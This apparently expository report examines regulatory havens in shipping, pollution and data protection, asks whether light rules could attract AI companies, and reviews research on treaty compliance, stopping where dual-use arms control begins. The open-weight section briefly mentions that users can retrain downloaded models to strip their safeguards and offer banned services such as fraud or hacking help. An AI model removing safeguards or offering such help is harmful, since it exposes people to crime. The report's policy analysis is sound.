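Every merchant ship flies the flag of the country where it is registered, and that country's law governs the ship on the high seas. An open registry accepts foreign-owned ships, whose owners may save on taxes and crew wages. At the start of 2026, owners in Greece, China and Japan had the largest fleets, but Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands had the largest registers, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026), a statistics page from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The Maritime Executive's *Big Three* (2026) puts the combined share of these three registers at 45.1% of the world's tonnage. The Greek newspaper To Vima reports that Greek owners had 4,555 of their 5,124 ships under foreign flags in January 2025.

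This market share has not made the host countries rich. A ship changes its flag through paperwork and may never visit its country of registration, so the country collects fees but gets few jobs. Panama, a tax haven as well as a leading registry, hardly grew in Hines's figures, and Liberia is still among the world's poorest countries. Companies based in Virginia run the Liberian and Marshall Islands registries. This helps explain how a registry can outlast a civil war, but it also means some of the income stays in the United States. Since registries compete for ships, owners have probably kept most of the savings.

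Crews and foreign coasts carry much of the risk from a badly run ship. In 1967 the Liberian-flagged tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall, and its oil polluted beaches in Britain and France.

Coastal states responded by inspecting foreign ships in their ports, and the big open registries kept their business by becoming stricter. According to MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries have at most one negative mark each on 19 criteria. The shipowners' own trade body compiles that scorecard, but Liberia also does well in port inspections. Lloyd's List reports that it is on the top-tier lists of both the Paris and Tokyo inspection systems.

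Panama has been removing shadow-fleet ships, which carry oil in breach of sanctions, from its registry, and such ships have moved to small and often fake registries. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the German shipping institute ISL, shows that Panama's tonnage fell 3.9% from 2024, while Liberia's rose 6.1%. The leading registries still compete on cost and service, but no longer by tolerating bad ships.

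### Pollution havens

The pollution haven hypothesis predicts that polluting industries will move to countries with weaker environmental rules. Karlsson (2025) re-examines it in *Do stringent environmental regulations really hurt competitiveness?* According to Taylor's *Unbundling the Pollution Haven Hypothesis*, it played a part in the debate over the North American Free Trade Agreement, whose opponents predicted an environmental disaster in Mexico and a jobs disaster in the United States and Canada.

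Economists have generally found that strict pollution rules make a country somewhat less competitive in polluting industries, but they have found no clear evidence that freer trade concentrates these industries in the countries with the weakest rules. One reason may be that pollution control is a small part of most firms' costs. If it adds 2% to the cost of making steel, a plant in a country with weak rules will win some orders, but more expensive freight or an unreliable power supply could easily cost it more than it saves.

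People in the host country also breathe most of the smoke, so voters there soon see the harm from lax rules. (Greenhouse gases are different, because their harm spreads across the world.) Other countries could cancel any remaining advantage with a duty on dirty imports. Taylor says the hypothesis, if true, would support such a duty.

### Investment after the EU's data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. The United States' position resembled staying out of a treaty, because it declined to follow the EU's rules but did not loosen its own.

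*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU with those in the United States and the rest of the world, before and after GDPR took effect. PR Newswire's *Analysis GDPR data regulation hurts EU economic growth* reports the results as 26.1% fewer deals a month in the EU and 33.8% less money per deal. The journal version, *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, reports that new, data-related and consumer-facing ventures suffered most. A follow-up, *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019), found a larger drop when the lead investor and the venture were not in the same state or union.

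Together, the two headline figures imply that EU ventures raised about half as much as they otherwise would have, which is a lot to attribute to one law in its first year. Part of this may come from comparing the EU with the United States, because a deal that moves from one to the other lowers the first total and raises the second. If each had 100 deals and 10 moved from the EU to the United States, the EU would have 90 deals and the United States 110. That is a relative fall of 18%, although the EU lost only 10% of its deals. Data Catalyst, the research group behind the press release, also helped to fund the work.

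American ventures gained relative to European ones, but some of the money that European ventures missed out on may not have been invested anywhere. European founders bore the cost, while people in countries with weaker laws went without the privacy protection. It is unknown whether the funding gap lasted, and the long-run effect is described as unclear even in the press release. Brazil and India have since passed broadly similar laws, and an American company that serves customers in the EU must follow the GDPR anyway.

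### When laxity paid

These cases suggest a limit on what a haven can earn. The most it can charge a company, in taxes or fees, is

saving from looser rules − cost of moving − sales lost abroad − allowance for an unreliable host.

Suppose a company would gain 100 by moving to a haven with lax rules, but would lose 60 through lost sales and other drawbacks. The haven can charge it up to 40, or no more than 15 if a rival haven offers the same terms for 15. If other states restrict their markets so that the lost sales rise to 80, the company is better off at home. The haven itself gains only if the fees and jobs are worth more than the harm it suffers.

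| Condition | Tax | Shipping | Pollution | Data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule costs companies a lot | Yes | Yes | Usually not | For some young firms |
| The activity moves easily | Yes, on paper | Yes, on paper | No | Investors' money does |
| The harm falls elsewhere | Yes | Mostly | Not for local pollution | Partly |
| Outside markets stay open | Yes, but the top-up now removes much of the saving | For ships that pass inspection | Mostly | Yes, under EU rules |
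| Companies trust the host | Yes | Yes, partly through foreign managers | Varies | Yes |

The first two conditions best separate tax and shipping from pollution. Companies moved much more readily when they could save a lot by changing an address than when they had to build a new plant. A government that wants to host AI companies would need to know which case its offer resembles, since a trained model is much easier to move than a data centre.

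Trust in the host country matters most when it could seize a company's assets. Liberia shows that a weak state can gain some of that trust by hiring outsiders, at least for a business that consists of certificates and records. The location of the harm seems to matter less to companies than to the host country, whose voters may turn against a business that poisons them.

Other states have most control over how much a haven's users save and over access to their own markets. They could change either without the havens' consent, but they had to act together. Tax havens grew for decades before that happened, and shipping registries kept their ships by accepting higher standards. Competition between havens can also eliminate the gain, even if other states do nothing, and it becomes more likely as more governments notice that a haven is doing well.

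## Could light regulation build an AI industry?

A government that hopes to attract AI companies with loose rules has to consider which of their activities would move, because a company may train its models in one country, run them in another, keep its headquarters in a third and sell worldwide. Each activity has its own needs, and loose rules meet few of them.

| Activity | What it needs most | What light rules could do |
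|---|---|---|
| Training | Power, chips and capital | Attract training runs that other states forbid or delay |
| Hosting (running models for users) | Power, chips and good connections | Help a little, mainly through faster building permits |
| Headquarters | Skilled people and investors | Move a legal address more easily than a research team |
| Sales | Customers | Very little, because the customer's country sets the rules |

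Training is the best candidate for relocation, because users don't need quick replies from a model that is still being trained. Hosting can also be located far from users. A signal takes about 0.11 seconds to travel 11,000 km through optical fibre and back, a delay few chatbot users would notice. But some customers must keep personal data in their own country, and a remote region may have too few cables.

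### Where the data centres and developers are

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up there, with about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself, and the remaining 18% elsewhere. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that Europe has roughly 5%. It projects that Europe's data centres will grow about tenfold by 2031, but that its share will barely rise because other regions are building too.

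Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, more than ten times as many as in any other country. (A count like this gives a small server hall the same weight as a giant campus.)

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. A country that wants to host a very large data centre will therefore probably negotiate with an American company, and it may also need American permission to import the chips.

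Frontier developers are even more concentrated. A chart by Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, divides training compute by the countries associated with each model. The United States and China account for nearly all of it, and other countries have very little, whether their rules are strict or loose.

Capital, engineers and a large home market explain which countries lead in AI better than the strictness of their rules does. The five American companies already held 63% of the world's compute a year before President Trump signed an order in January 2025 that rescinded several of his predecessor's AI safety measures. China is in second place even though it requires security assessments and political censorship of public AI services.

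### What Argentina offered and what it got

President Javier Milei has presented Argentina as a country with cheap energy and light regulation. In May 2024 he went to Silicon Valley to court the heads of Apple, OpenAI, Google and Meta. His government's written offer mostly covers tax and currency rules. The Next Web's *Tech companies are scouting Argentine Patagonia for AI data centres, Reuters reports* describes an incentive scheme called RIGI, which gives large investments a 25% corporate tax rate and 30 years of stable tax, customs and currency rules. A bill for a successor scheme would cut the rate to 15% for projects above $1 billion. Congress had not passed it by September 2026.

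In October 2025, two weeks before Argentina's midterm elections, Milei's office announced a data centre in Patagonia as part of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres. It would cost up to $25 billion and draw up to 500 megawatts (MW), with construction starting in 2026. OpenAI had signed a letter of intent with a local company, Sur Energy. *Chau GPT?* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reported that nobody had submitted the project to RIGI more than six months after the announcement. In September 2026, Miller reported for Reuters that Argentina still had only small data centres and that OpenAI had not signed a final contract.

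Investors' doubts were about politics and infrastructure. Some were waiting for the 2027 presidential election, and the organiser of a tour of Patagonian sites had postponed it three times. A 30-year promise is worth less if investors fear that the next president will break it. The same fear made low taxes less attractive in badly governed tax havens. Pampa Energía, a power company with its own plan for a 500 MW site, told Miller that the electrical equipment alone would cost almost $900 million.

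Amazon is going ahead with a large data centre in Chile, and Google is building one in Uruguay. Brazil has 660 MW of data centre capacity under construction, according to figures from the property company JLL cited by S&P Global. One Brazilian executive told S&P Global that every new project there has to run entirely on renewable energy because most of the big technology companies demand it. Universidad Austral's *Mega AI data centers* (2026) points out that Argentina's bill sets no environmental requirements, but that may do little to attract tenants who set stricter requirements themselves.

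A rough calculation shows why tax matters less than a working site. Suppose a $25 billion data centre makes $2.5 billion a year in profit. Cutting the tax rate from 25% to 15% would save its owner $250 million a year. But if $15 billion of the cost is chips that last five years, each month they sit idle wastes $250 million, so a one-month delay in connecting the power would cancel a year of tax savings.

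The host might not gain many jobs either. Sur Energy's co-founder expected thousands of workers during construction but only about 100 once the site was running.

### What the United Arab Emirates built

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) got much further. Its offer relied more on state-backed companies, energy and close ties with Washington than on any promise of loose AI rules. G42, an Emirati technology group, is building Stargate UAE through its subsidiary Khazna, together with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. In December 2025, a speaker at an investment summit promised that the first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). The whole campus was planned at 5,000 MW.

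By early December 2026, Khazna had finished the two buildings for the first 200 MW and was starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. That is a few months late, which is not bad for a project of this size, but 200 MW is only 4% of the planned campus. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* lists a single site under construction in Texas at 857 MW.

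War has since made the rest of the campus less certain. Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states in March 2026 and damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE. A month later, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate as a target. A country that hosts another power's most valuable computers may therefore become a target for some of that power's enemies. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the government is now planning a network of smaller sites, some underground, with air defences around them. Reuters could not establish whether the government had approved the plan or what it would cost.

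Saudi Arabia took a different approach in 2025, when it consulted on a draft law that would let foreign governments and companies keep data in Saudi data centres under foreign law. This would appeal to customers who want familiar rules, including strict ones.

Two projects can't show how much light regulation matters by itself, but the UAE, which had money and committed partners, got its buildings, while Argentina's generous tax offer led only to a letter of intent.

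### How companies use differences between rules

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe AI regulation as a game between governments and companies. A government decides whether to regulate, and if it does, companies decide whether to comply or evade the rules. The government can then tolerate partial evasion or enforce harder, for example by applying its law to conduct abroad. Companies can respond by leaving the market, as Google and Meta chose to do in China rather than comply with censorship.

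When several countries are involved, companies gain two more options. They can move an activity to wherever the rules suit them (regulatory arbitrage), or persuade a regulator to serve their interests instead of the public's (regulatory capture). Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured Ireland's privacy regulator to block enforcement of EU data protection law, and that the French AI company Mistral partly did the same with EU rules on AI. The Irish regulator did fine Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, but only after other European regulators had overruled its plan to impose no fine.

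They see four possible outcomes for the world:

- **Multiple local regimes.** Countries keep different rules and tolerate some arbitrage. This works best when compliance is cheap and companies gain little from selling one product everywhere.
- **International harmonisation.** Differences become so expensive that companies themselves ask for common rules. Governments have moved some way towards this in reviewing company mergers.
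- **Unilateral imposition.** One large market sets a strict rule, and companies follow it worldwide because separate versions would cost too much.
- **Global fragmentation.** Governments insist on their own rules whatever the cost, so companies build separate products or abandon some markets.

A small state with loose rules would gain most under the first outcome, because companies could move there and still sell abroad. Under unilateral imposition it would gain little, since companies would follow the strict rule anyway. Fragmentation could leave companies based there with only a small local market.

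Lancieri and colleagues expect a form of fragmentation in which states guard what they consider strategic, such as computing power and training data, and cooperate in smaller groups when they benefit from doing so. Their journal article, *AI regulation* (2025), supports the argument with examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. The model classifies possible outcomes but does not estimate how much business would move. AI treaties have progressed slowly since then, which fits the prediction, but several simpler explanations would also fit.

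### Selling to Europe from somewhere else

The EU's AI Act, which is in force, limits what a company can gain by moving to a country with lighter rules. It applies to any company, wherever it is based, that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, and to foreign companies whose AI systems produce output for use in the EU. A developer that trained a model in Patagonia and sold it in Paris would have the same basic duties as a developer in Paris, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of its training data. If the training run exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the developer would normally also have to test for serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine the maker of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

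The Act does have gaps. It exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and most research before a product's release. It would also have little effect on a company that trained a powerful model outside the EU and used it only in its own laboratory there, because the Act's rules depend on sales.

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how the EU's large market lets it set standards for the world. Apple, for instance, switched to USB-C charging worldwide after the EU required it. The effect depends on the cost of making two versions of a product. If a version built to looser rules would earn a company an extra €200 million a year outside the EU and cost €50 million a year to maintain, the company will sell both versions. If the second version would cost €500 million a year, the company will sell the EU version everywhere.

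AI rules about the model itself will probably spread further than rules about how a product behaves. A company can show a warning label or switch off a banned feature only in the countries that require it, at almost no cost. Training one model for Europe and another for everyone else is harder, and a safety test done for European regulators covers the same model in Brazil.

Lancieri and colleagues think a Brussels effect for AI is unlikely in the short to medium term. Instead of selling a separate European version, companies can release a product late in Europe or not at all, as Meta and Apple have done with some AI products, citing legal uncertainty. Users elsewhere still get the product on looser terms. The United States has also pressed other governments to regulate less, so it may support companies that resist European rules.

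The EU has become less committed to its own AI rules. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI. That November it proposed delaying the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The proposed delay did not cover the main duties on general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier AI. But it showed foreign companies that waiting and lobbying can work, which makes them less likely to rebuild their products around European law.

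### What a lax state could still gain

Light rules are more likely to help a country use AI than to help it build frontier models. If a hospital or taxi company needs no special permit, it can start using AI sooner and learn from real customers. A country with few doctors may also reasonably accept a diagnostic tool that a country with many would reject. These gains don't require a giant data centre, so poor countries can benefit too.

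Light regulation helped Arizona get self-driving taxis years before most of the world. In December 2016 Uber moved its test cars there after California revoked their registrations, and Arizona's governor welcomed them. Waymo, another developer, also tested cars there and in 2020 opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the Phoenix area, but it kept its headquarters in California.

Arizona also bore some of the harm from its light regulation. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in the city of Tempe. The governor suspended Uber's tests, and the company closed its operation in the state. When a government loosens the rules on using AI, its own residents are usually the first to suffer when it fails. But a model trained in one country may mostly harm others, which makes lax training rules more tempting for the host.

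For large powers, the main argument for laxity is speed. China dropped a draft licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, and the legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. But Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that giving up safety rules to win a race makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow developers down substantially, and being first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

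On the first, Abiri points to how quickly China caught up. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. China narrowed the gap even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure and attracted $109 billion of private AI investment in 2024, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Ideas spread through published research, stolen secrets and people who change jobs.

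These figures somewhat overstate the convergence. The best models were already close to the maximum score on MMLU, so the gap had to shrink. Even so, if a company moves to a state with lax rules to save a few months, its rivals may catch up before the new data centre opens.

Abiri's second point, that good rules often help innovation, has weaker support. Much of the research behind it concerns environmental regulation, where compliance is usually a small part of a company's costs. European venture deals also fell after the EU's data protection law, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that investment flows towards regulated markets. Rules can slow young companies down, and a government may reasonably want to spare them some of the paperwork.

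The third point depends on what a government gives up. Dropping a duplicate reporting form loses almost no safety, but if a government drops security checks at a company with a dangerous model, thieves may take the model, and the country then faces a new threat without the lead it hoped for. Other governments can also loosen their rules in response, which leaves every country with more risk and no gain on the others.

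### What open-weight models change

A small state can now get a near-frontier model without attracting a frontier developer. The researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that in December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. A ministry or company can download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers, and the developer can't switch it off later.

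The cost of running AI models is falling quickly too. Abiri cites a 280-fold drop in the price of running a model of a given ability between November 2022 and October 2024, or about 19-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) puts the more recent rate at about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a service that costs $1 million to run today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two.

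Open-weight models weaken one reason to join a treaty. If members shared access to their best closed models, a state outside would be about three months behind, which many governments could tolerate. Open-weight models also weaken the case for becoming a haven, because a country can get most of the practical benefit of frontier AI without hosting its developers. But they make one kind of haven easier to run. Users can retrain a downloaded model to remove its safeguards, so a few people with rented chips could offer services that other countries forbid, such as help with fraud or hacking.

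Training a new model is more demanding, though old frontiers are now within reach. Take a run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU's threshold. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 10,000 of them run at 40% of that speed, the training time is

3 × 10²⁵ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 7.5 million seconds,

or about 87 days. Stanford HAI puts the world's AI computing capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, so this run would need less than 0.1% of it. A run 100 times larger would take the same chips about 24 years. To finish it in 87 days, the state would need a million of them, or about 6% of that capacity, and it could hardly assemble so many without help from a large company or a foreign government.

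A small state that relies on open-weight models depends on the companies that release them. If China joined a treaty that restricted such releases, the state could keep using the models it had already downloaded, but it would have to find another supplier for new ones or fall further behind with each new generation.

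## Do states keep treaties that carry no penalties?

Many treaties, including the Council of Europe's convention on AI, contain hardly any penalties, yet governments seem to keep most of their promises. A state that weighed only its own gains and losses would break such a treaty whenever it gained more by doing so than the treaty was worth to it. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about why states comply. An AI treaty could rely on reports and technical help if states comply mainly out of habit and duty. But if they comply because they promise only what is easy for them to do, a treaty that capped training runs would need much stronger enforcement.

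### The case for help over punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, assume that states tend to comply. Officials have little time to reassess the benefits and drawbacks of every rule, so ministries follow treaties by routine. States also help write the treaties they join, and years of negotiation can change what a government thinks its interests are. Officials feel bound by law too, and anyone who proposes an outright breach must persuade sceptical colleagues.

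Chayes and Chayes admit that nobody can verify their assumption that states generally tend to comply with treaties. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that record into a compliance rate.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes think governments seldom break treaties deliberately, and they trace most breaches to vague rules, weak capacity or the time that social and economic change takes. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for example, required the United States and the Soviet Union to put early-warning radars on the periphery of their territory. The Soviet Union placed some radars as far as 400 km from the border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built one at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 km from the nearest border. After years of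 argument, the Soviet government admitted that this radar was a breach and agreed to remove it. The United States never seriously considered leaving the treaty during the dispute.

Chayes and Chayes compare this tolerance to the policing of a speed limit. Most American drivers go a little too fast, and the police accept this as long as few go much faster. A treaty can likewise survive some breaches if states keep to its central bargain. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and often ineffective, so Chayes and Chayes prefer other ways for governments to bring one another into line. This school usually proposes clearer procedures for disputes, technical and financial help, and more openness. *Generating Compliance with Multilateral Treaties* (Foster and Voigt, 2024) describes the committees that many treaties now have for this purpose.

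However, a treaty can fail even when its members comply with it. Members of the international whaling convention kept to their quotas, but whale numbers crashed because the quotas were too high.

### The reply: states make easy promises

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that high compliance may only mean that states choose undemanding treaties. It gives the example of a school official who finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes than others, and concludes that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that those orchestras now play easier music.

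One measure of a treaty's difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. By this measure, some famous agreements were shallow. The SALT II arms agreement of 1979 cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%, roughly as both sides had planned.

Deeper treaties need stronger enforcement because they make cheating more tempting. Suppose the other side answers a breach by suspending cooperation for T periods. This deters cheating if

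g ≤ b × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ),

where g is the one-off gain from cheating, b is what cooperation is worth to the state in each period, and δ is the weight it gives to the next period relative to the present one. With δ = 0.95, a two-period suspension deters a gain of up to 1.85 × b, and a permanent one deters up to 19 × b.

As a treaty gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefit of continued cooperation. Downs and colleagues model two countries that would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Threatening to suspend the agreement for two periods is enough to deter cheating on a 5% tariff cut. The largest cut that any suspension can protect is about 37%, and that requires a threat to end cooperation permanently. A breach that gave one state a decisive lead in AI would be harder still to deter this way, because that state might not miss the treaty afterward.

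Both schools cite oil tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 a treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but discharges ran at 3 to 30 times the limit. Governments then agreed to require separate ballast tanks, which reduced the need to discharge oil, and nearly every owner installed them. The tanks were expensive, but inspectors could easily see whether a ship had them, which supports the argument for openness. But a port could also detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Downs and colleagues reasonably conclude that inspection worked because failing it had consequences.

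The evidence from Downs and colleagues is less decisive elsewhere. World trade rules gained stronger enforcement as they became more demanding, but governments that were readier to cooperate may have accepted both stricter rules and stronger enforcement. Some arms agreements around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts without provisions for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was changing so much that its earlier behaviour is a poor guide to what it would have done without a treaty. This is plausible, but it also shows how hard it is to measure a treaty's depth. They also concede that new ideas, new technologies and changes in prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined.

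### Does a treaty change states or select them?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial trouble. Members that accept Article VIII of its founding agreement promise not to restrict payments for ordinary foreign trade. Other members could keep their restrictions under transitional rules for as long as they liked. In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), the political scientist Beth Simmons found that countries that had accepted the duty restricted payments less often, even after she adjusted for economic conditions. She argued that a public legal promise puts a government's reputation at stake. Her conclusion is disputed because much depends on which states choose to accept the duty.

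Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the countries that accepted the duty to leave payments free were different to begin with. In an invented example, 50 countries have strong finances and 50 have weak. Each year, 90% of the strong countries and 30% of the weak ones leave payments free, whether or not they have promised to. If 40 strong and 10 weak countries accept the duty, 78% of those that accept will leave payments free, compared with 42% of the others. This gap of 36 percentage points comes entirely from which countries accepted, because the promise did not change how any country behaved.

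If researchers can measure financial strength, they can compare countries of similar strength, and the gap disappears. But other differences are hard to measure, such as a finance minister's determination to keep payments unrestricted. Von Stein used a statistical model to account for these differences and found that the legal commitment had little effect of its own.

Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied the same year in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, objecting that von Stein's results depended on strong statistical assumptions. They matched countries that had accepted the duty with similar countries that had not, and still found an effect. They pointed out that a treaty can both attract states that are likely to comply and influence them once they have joined.

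Neither method settles how much a treaty changes states' behavior. Matching accounts only for differences between states that researchers can measure, while von Stein's method requires assumptions about those they can't. A raw compliance rate probably overstates a treaty's effect, though by an unknown amount. Even a treaty that only attracted states already planning to comply could be useful, because other governments could learn something about a state's plans from its willingness to join.

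### What 224 studies found

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, published by Steven Hoffman and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, was the first review to pool quantitative research on treaties across many fields, and its title is its main result. A search of 11 databases and 24,096 records produced 224 studies, according to Hoffman's summary for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 of these reported their results in enough detail to be combined, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, an interview with co-author Mathieu Poirier.

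The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour, so the team converted their results into Z-statistics. A Z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. By convention, a value above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant.

| Field or feature | Result |
|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Consistent effects in the intended direction |
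| Environment, human rights, humanitarian, maritime, security | No significant intended effect in any of the five fields |
| Enforcement provisions, outside trade and finance | The only design choice that showed promise |
| Complaint, oversight and transparency provisions, outside trade and finance | No link with better results |
| Size of the negotiating forum | Larger forums tended to produce weaker effects |
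| Timing | Larger effects when measured at signing than at later legal stages |

Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, give financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. They conclude that treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement provisions. They also suggest that the negotiations may influence governments more than the legal duties that follow, because effects were largest at signing. But von Stein's argument offers another explanation for that timing, which is that governments may sign when they are already changing course.

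The finding on enforcement supports Downs and colleagues, and the poor results for oversight and transparency are evidence against the softer approach. Trade treaties are harder to explain, because they worked with or without enforcement provisions, as Poirier told Nautilus. One reason may be that powerful trading partners can retaliate on their own, even when a treaty's text contains no penalties. Downs and colleagues report that between 1974 and 1994 the United States imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the world trade body of the time, independently of any action by that body.

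Pooling such different treaties has serious limits. A Z-statistic depends on an estimate's precision as well as its size. If one treaty raises trade by 30% with a standard error of 15 points, Z is 2. If another raises it by 2% with a standard error of half a point, Z is 4, although the effect is far smaller. Trade treaties may look better partly because customs offices record trade every year, while nobody can count the wars that a security treaty prevented.

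A lack of measurable effects doesn't prove that a treaty failed, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have studied some treaties too little to tell. The 53 treaties are a tiny fraction of more than 250,000 and probably not typical of them. States that agree to penalties may also already be more committed, which would bias the comparison by enforcement. However, the team planned its comparisons by field and enforcement in advance, in the protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely to have picked them to suit the results.

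The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an association with more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and face few consequences for ignoring them. But almost every country has joined the convention, so researchers have few non-members to compare with members. The result is better read as a warning that governments may sign treaties without following them than as proof that the convention harmed children.

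### Which AI duties would be hard to keep?

The depth of an AI rule varies by state, because the same limit can heavily burden one country and be irrelevant to another.

| Duty | Status in December 2026 | Who would give up a lot | Who would give up little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on one's own conduct | In the Council of Europe convention, which is not yet in force | Hardly anyone | Nearly everyone |
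| Not using AI to develop biological weapons | Proposed | A state with a secret weapons programme | States that already honour the existing ban on such weapons |
| Outside testing before release | Requested in the Finnish and Norwegian call, which is not binding | States whose companies are in a close race | States without frontier developers |
| A cap on training compute | Proposed | The United States and China | States that could not reach the cap |
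| Foreign inspection of military AI | Not in any AI treaty in force | States with advanced military AI | States without it |

The compliance rate would be a poor measure of whether a cap on training compute works. If only two of the UN's 193 members could exceed the cap and both did, 99% of states would still be complying. The level of the cap matters too, because a limit of 10²⁸ FLOP would restrict nobody if no developer planned a training run above 10²⁷. SALT II similarly allowed the weapons both sides already planned to build.

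States can fulfil even an easy duty badly. They have to report every year on how well they are prepared for health emergencies, but *Adoption of pandemic treaty is historic* notes that experts routinely question these self-assessments because governments can manipulate them. Outside evaluations are voluntary. A government could similarly overstate how good its AI safety laws are.

Chayes and Chayes would answer that weak treaties can be strengthened over time. European and North American governments signed a general convention on air pollution in 1979, agreed to limit sulphur emissions in 1985 and added limits on nitrogen oxides in 1988. An AI treaty could start with reports and shared definitions and add limits later. But the first air pollution limits took six years, which is a long time in AI (ChatGPT did not exist six years ago). A state that agrees to report may also still refuse the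 limits.

### When a government cannot keep its promise

A government may also sign a demanding treaty in good faith and fail to carry it out. Chayes and Chayes contrast a promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere with a promise to cut air pollution. Any state can keep the first, because only states run such tests. To keep the second, a government must change what power stations and drivers do, which takes laws, inspectors and money. A cap on AI training would be closer to the pollution case wherever private companies own the data centres.

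China's campaign against air pollution shows that even a strong central government can fail to control local officials. Between 2013 and 2017, some officials in the industrial provinces of Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling air monitors. Enforcement improved after Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials who had helped to attract an AI company could similarly accept false records of its chip use or warn it before an inspection, and China might then break a treaty without Beijing having decided to.

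Rich democracies also have trouble controlling what their companies export. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's nuclear programme got supplies from companies in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the most willing and able to prevent such sales.

A fine could give a central government a reason to send inspectors, though it would not train them, and it may seem unfair if the government did not know about the breach. Chayes and Chayes would hold a state responsible for passing the necessary laws and setting up the administration, but be more patient about the results. That approach suits pollution, where one factory adds little to the total, better than frontier AI, where a single hidden training run could produce the system the treaty was meant to prevent.

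Governments can also claim that they are unable to comply when they are able. Downs and colleagues describe rich countries that broke fishing agreements although they could have afforded to monitor their boats. Their governments saw little point in restraining their own crews while other countries' crews ignored the rules. Other states can test a claim of incapacity by offering equipment, training and joint inspections, which a government that truly lacks control has good reason to accept. But an honest government might also refuse foreign inspectors for security reasons.

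## How did states evade earlier treaties on dual-use technology?

The Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya and Syria all joined treaties that banned a weapon, then secretly worked on that weapon or kept it. A government that turns inspectors away may be hiding a breach or guarding secrets unrelated to the treaty. Outsiders find it hardest to tell which when the technology is dual-use, because a weapons programme can share equipment, staff and even buildings with lawful civilian work.

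### Why some technologies resist arms control

Coe and Vaynman point out that proving compliance can expose a state's other secrets. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe build on this in *Dual Use Deception* (2023), arguing that two properties of a technology determine how serious the problem is.

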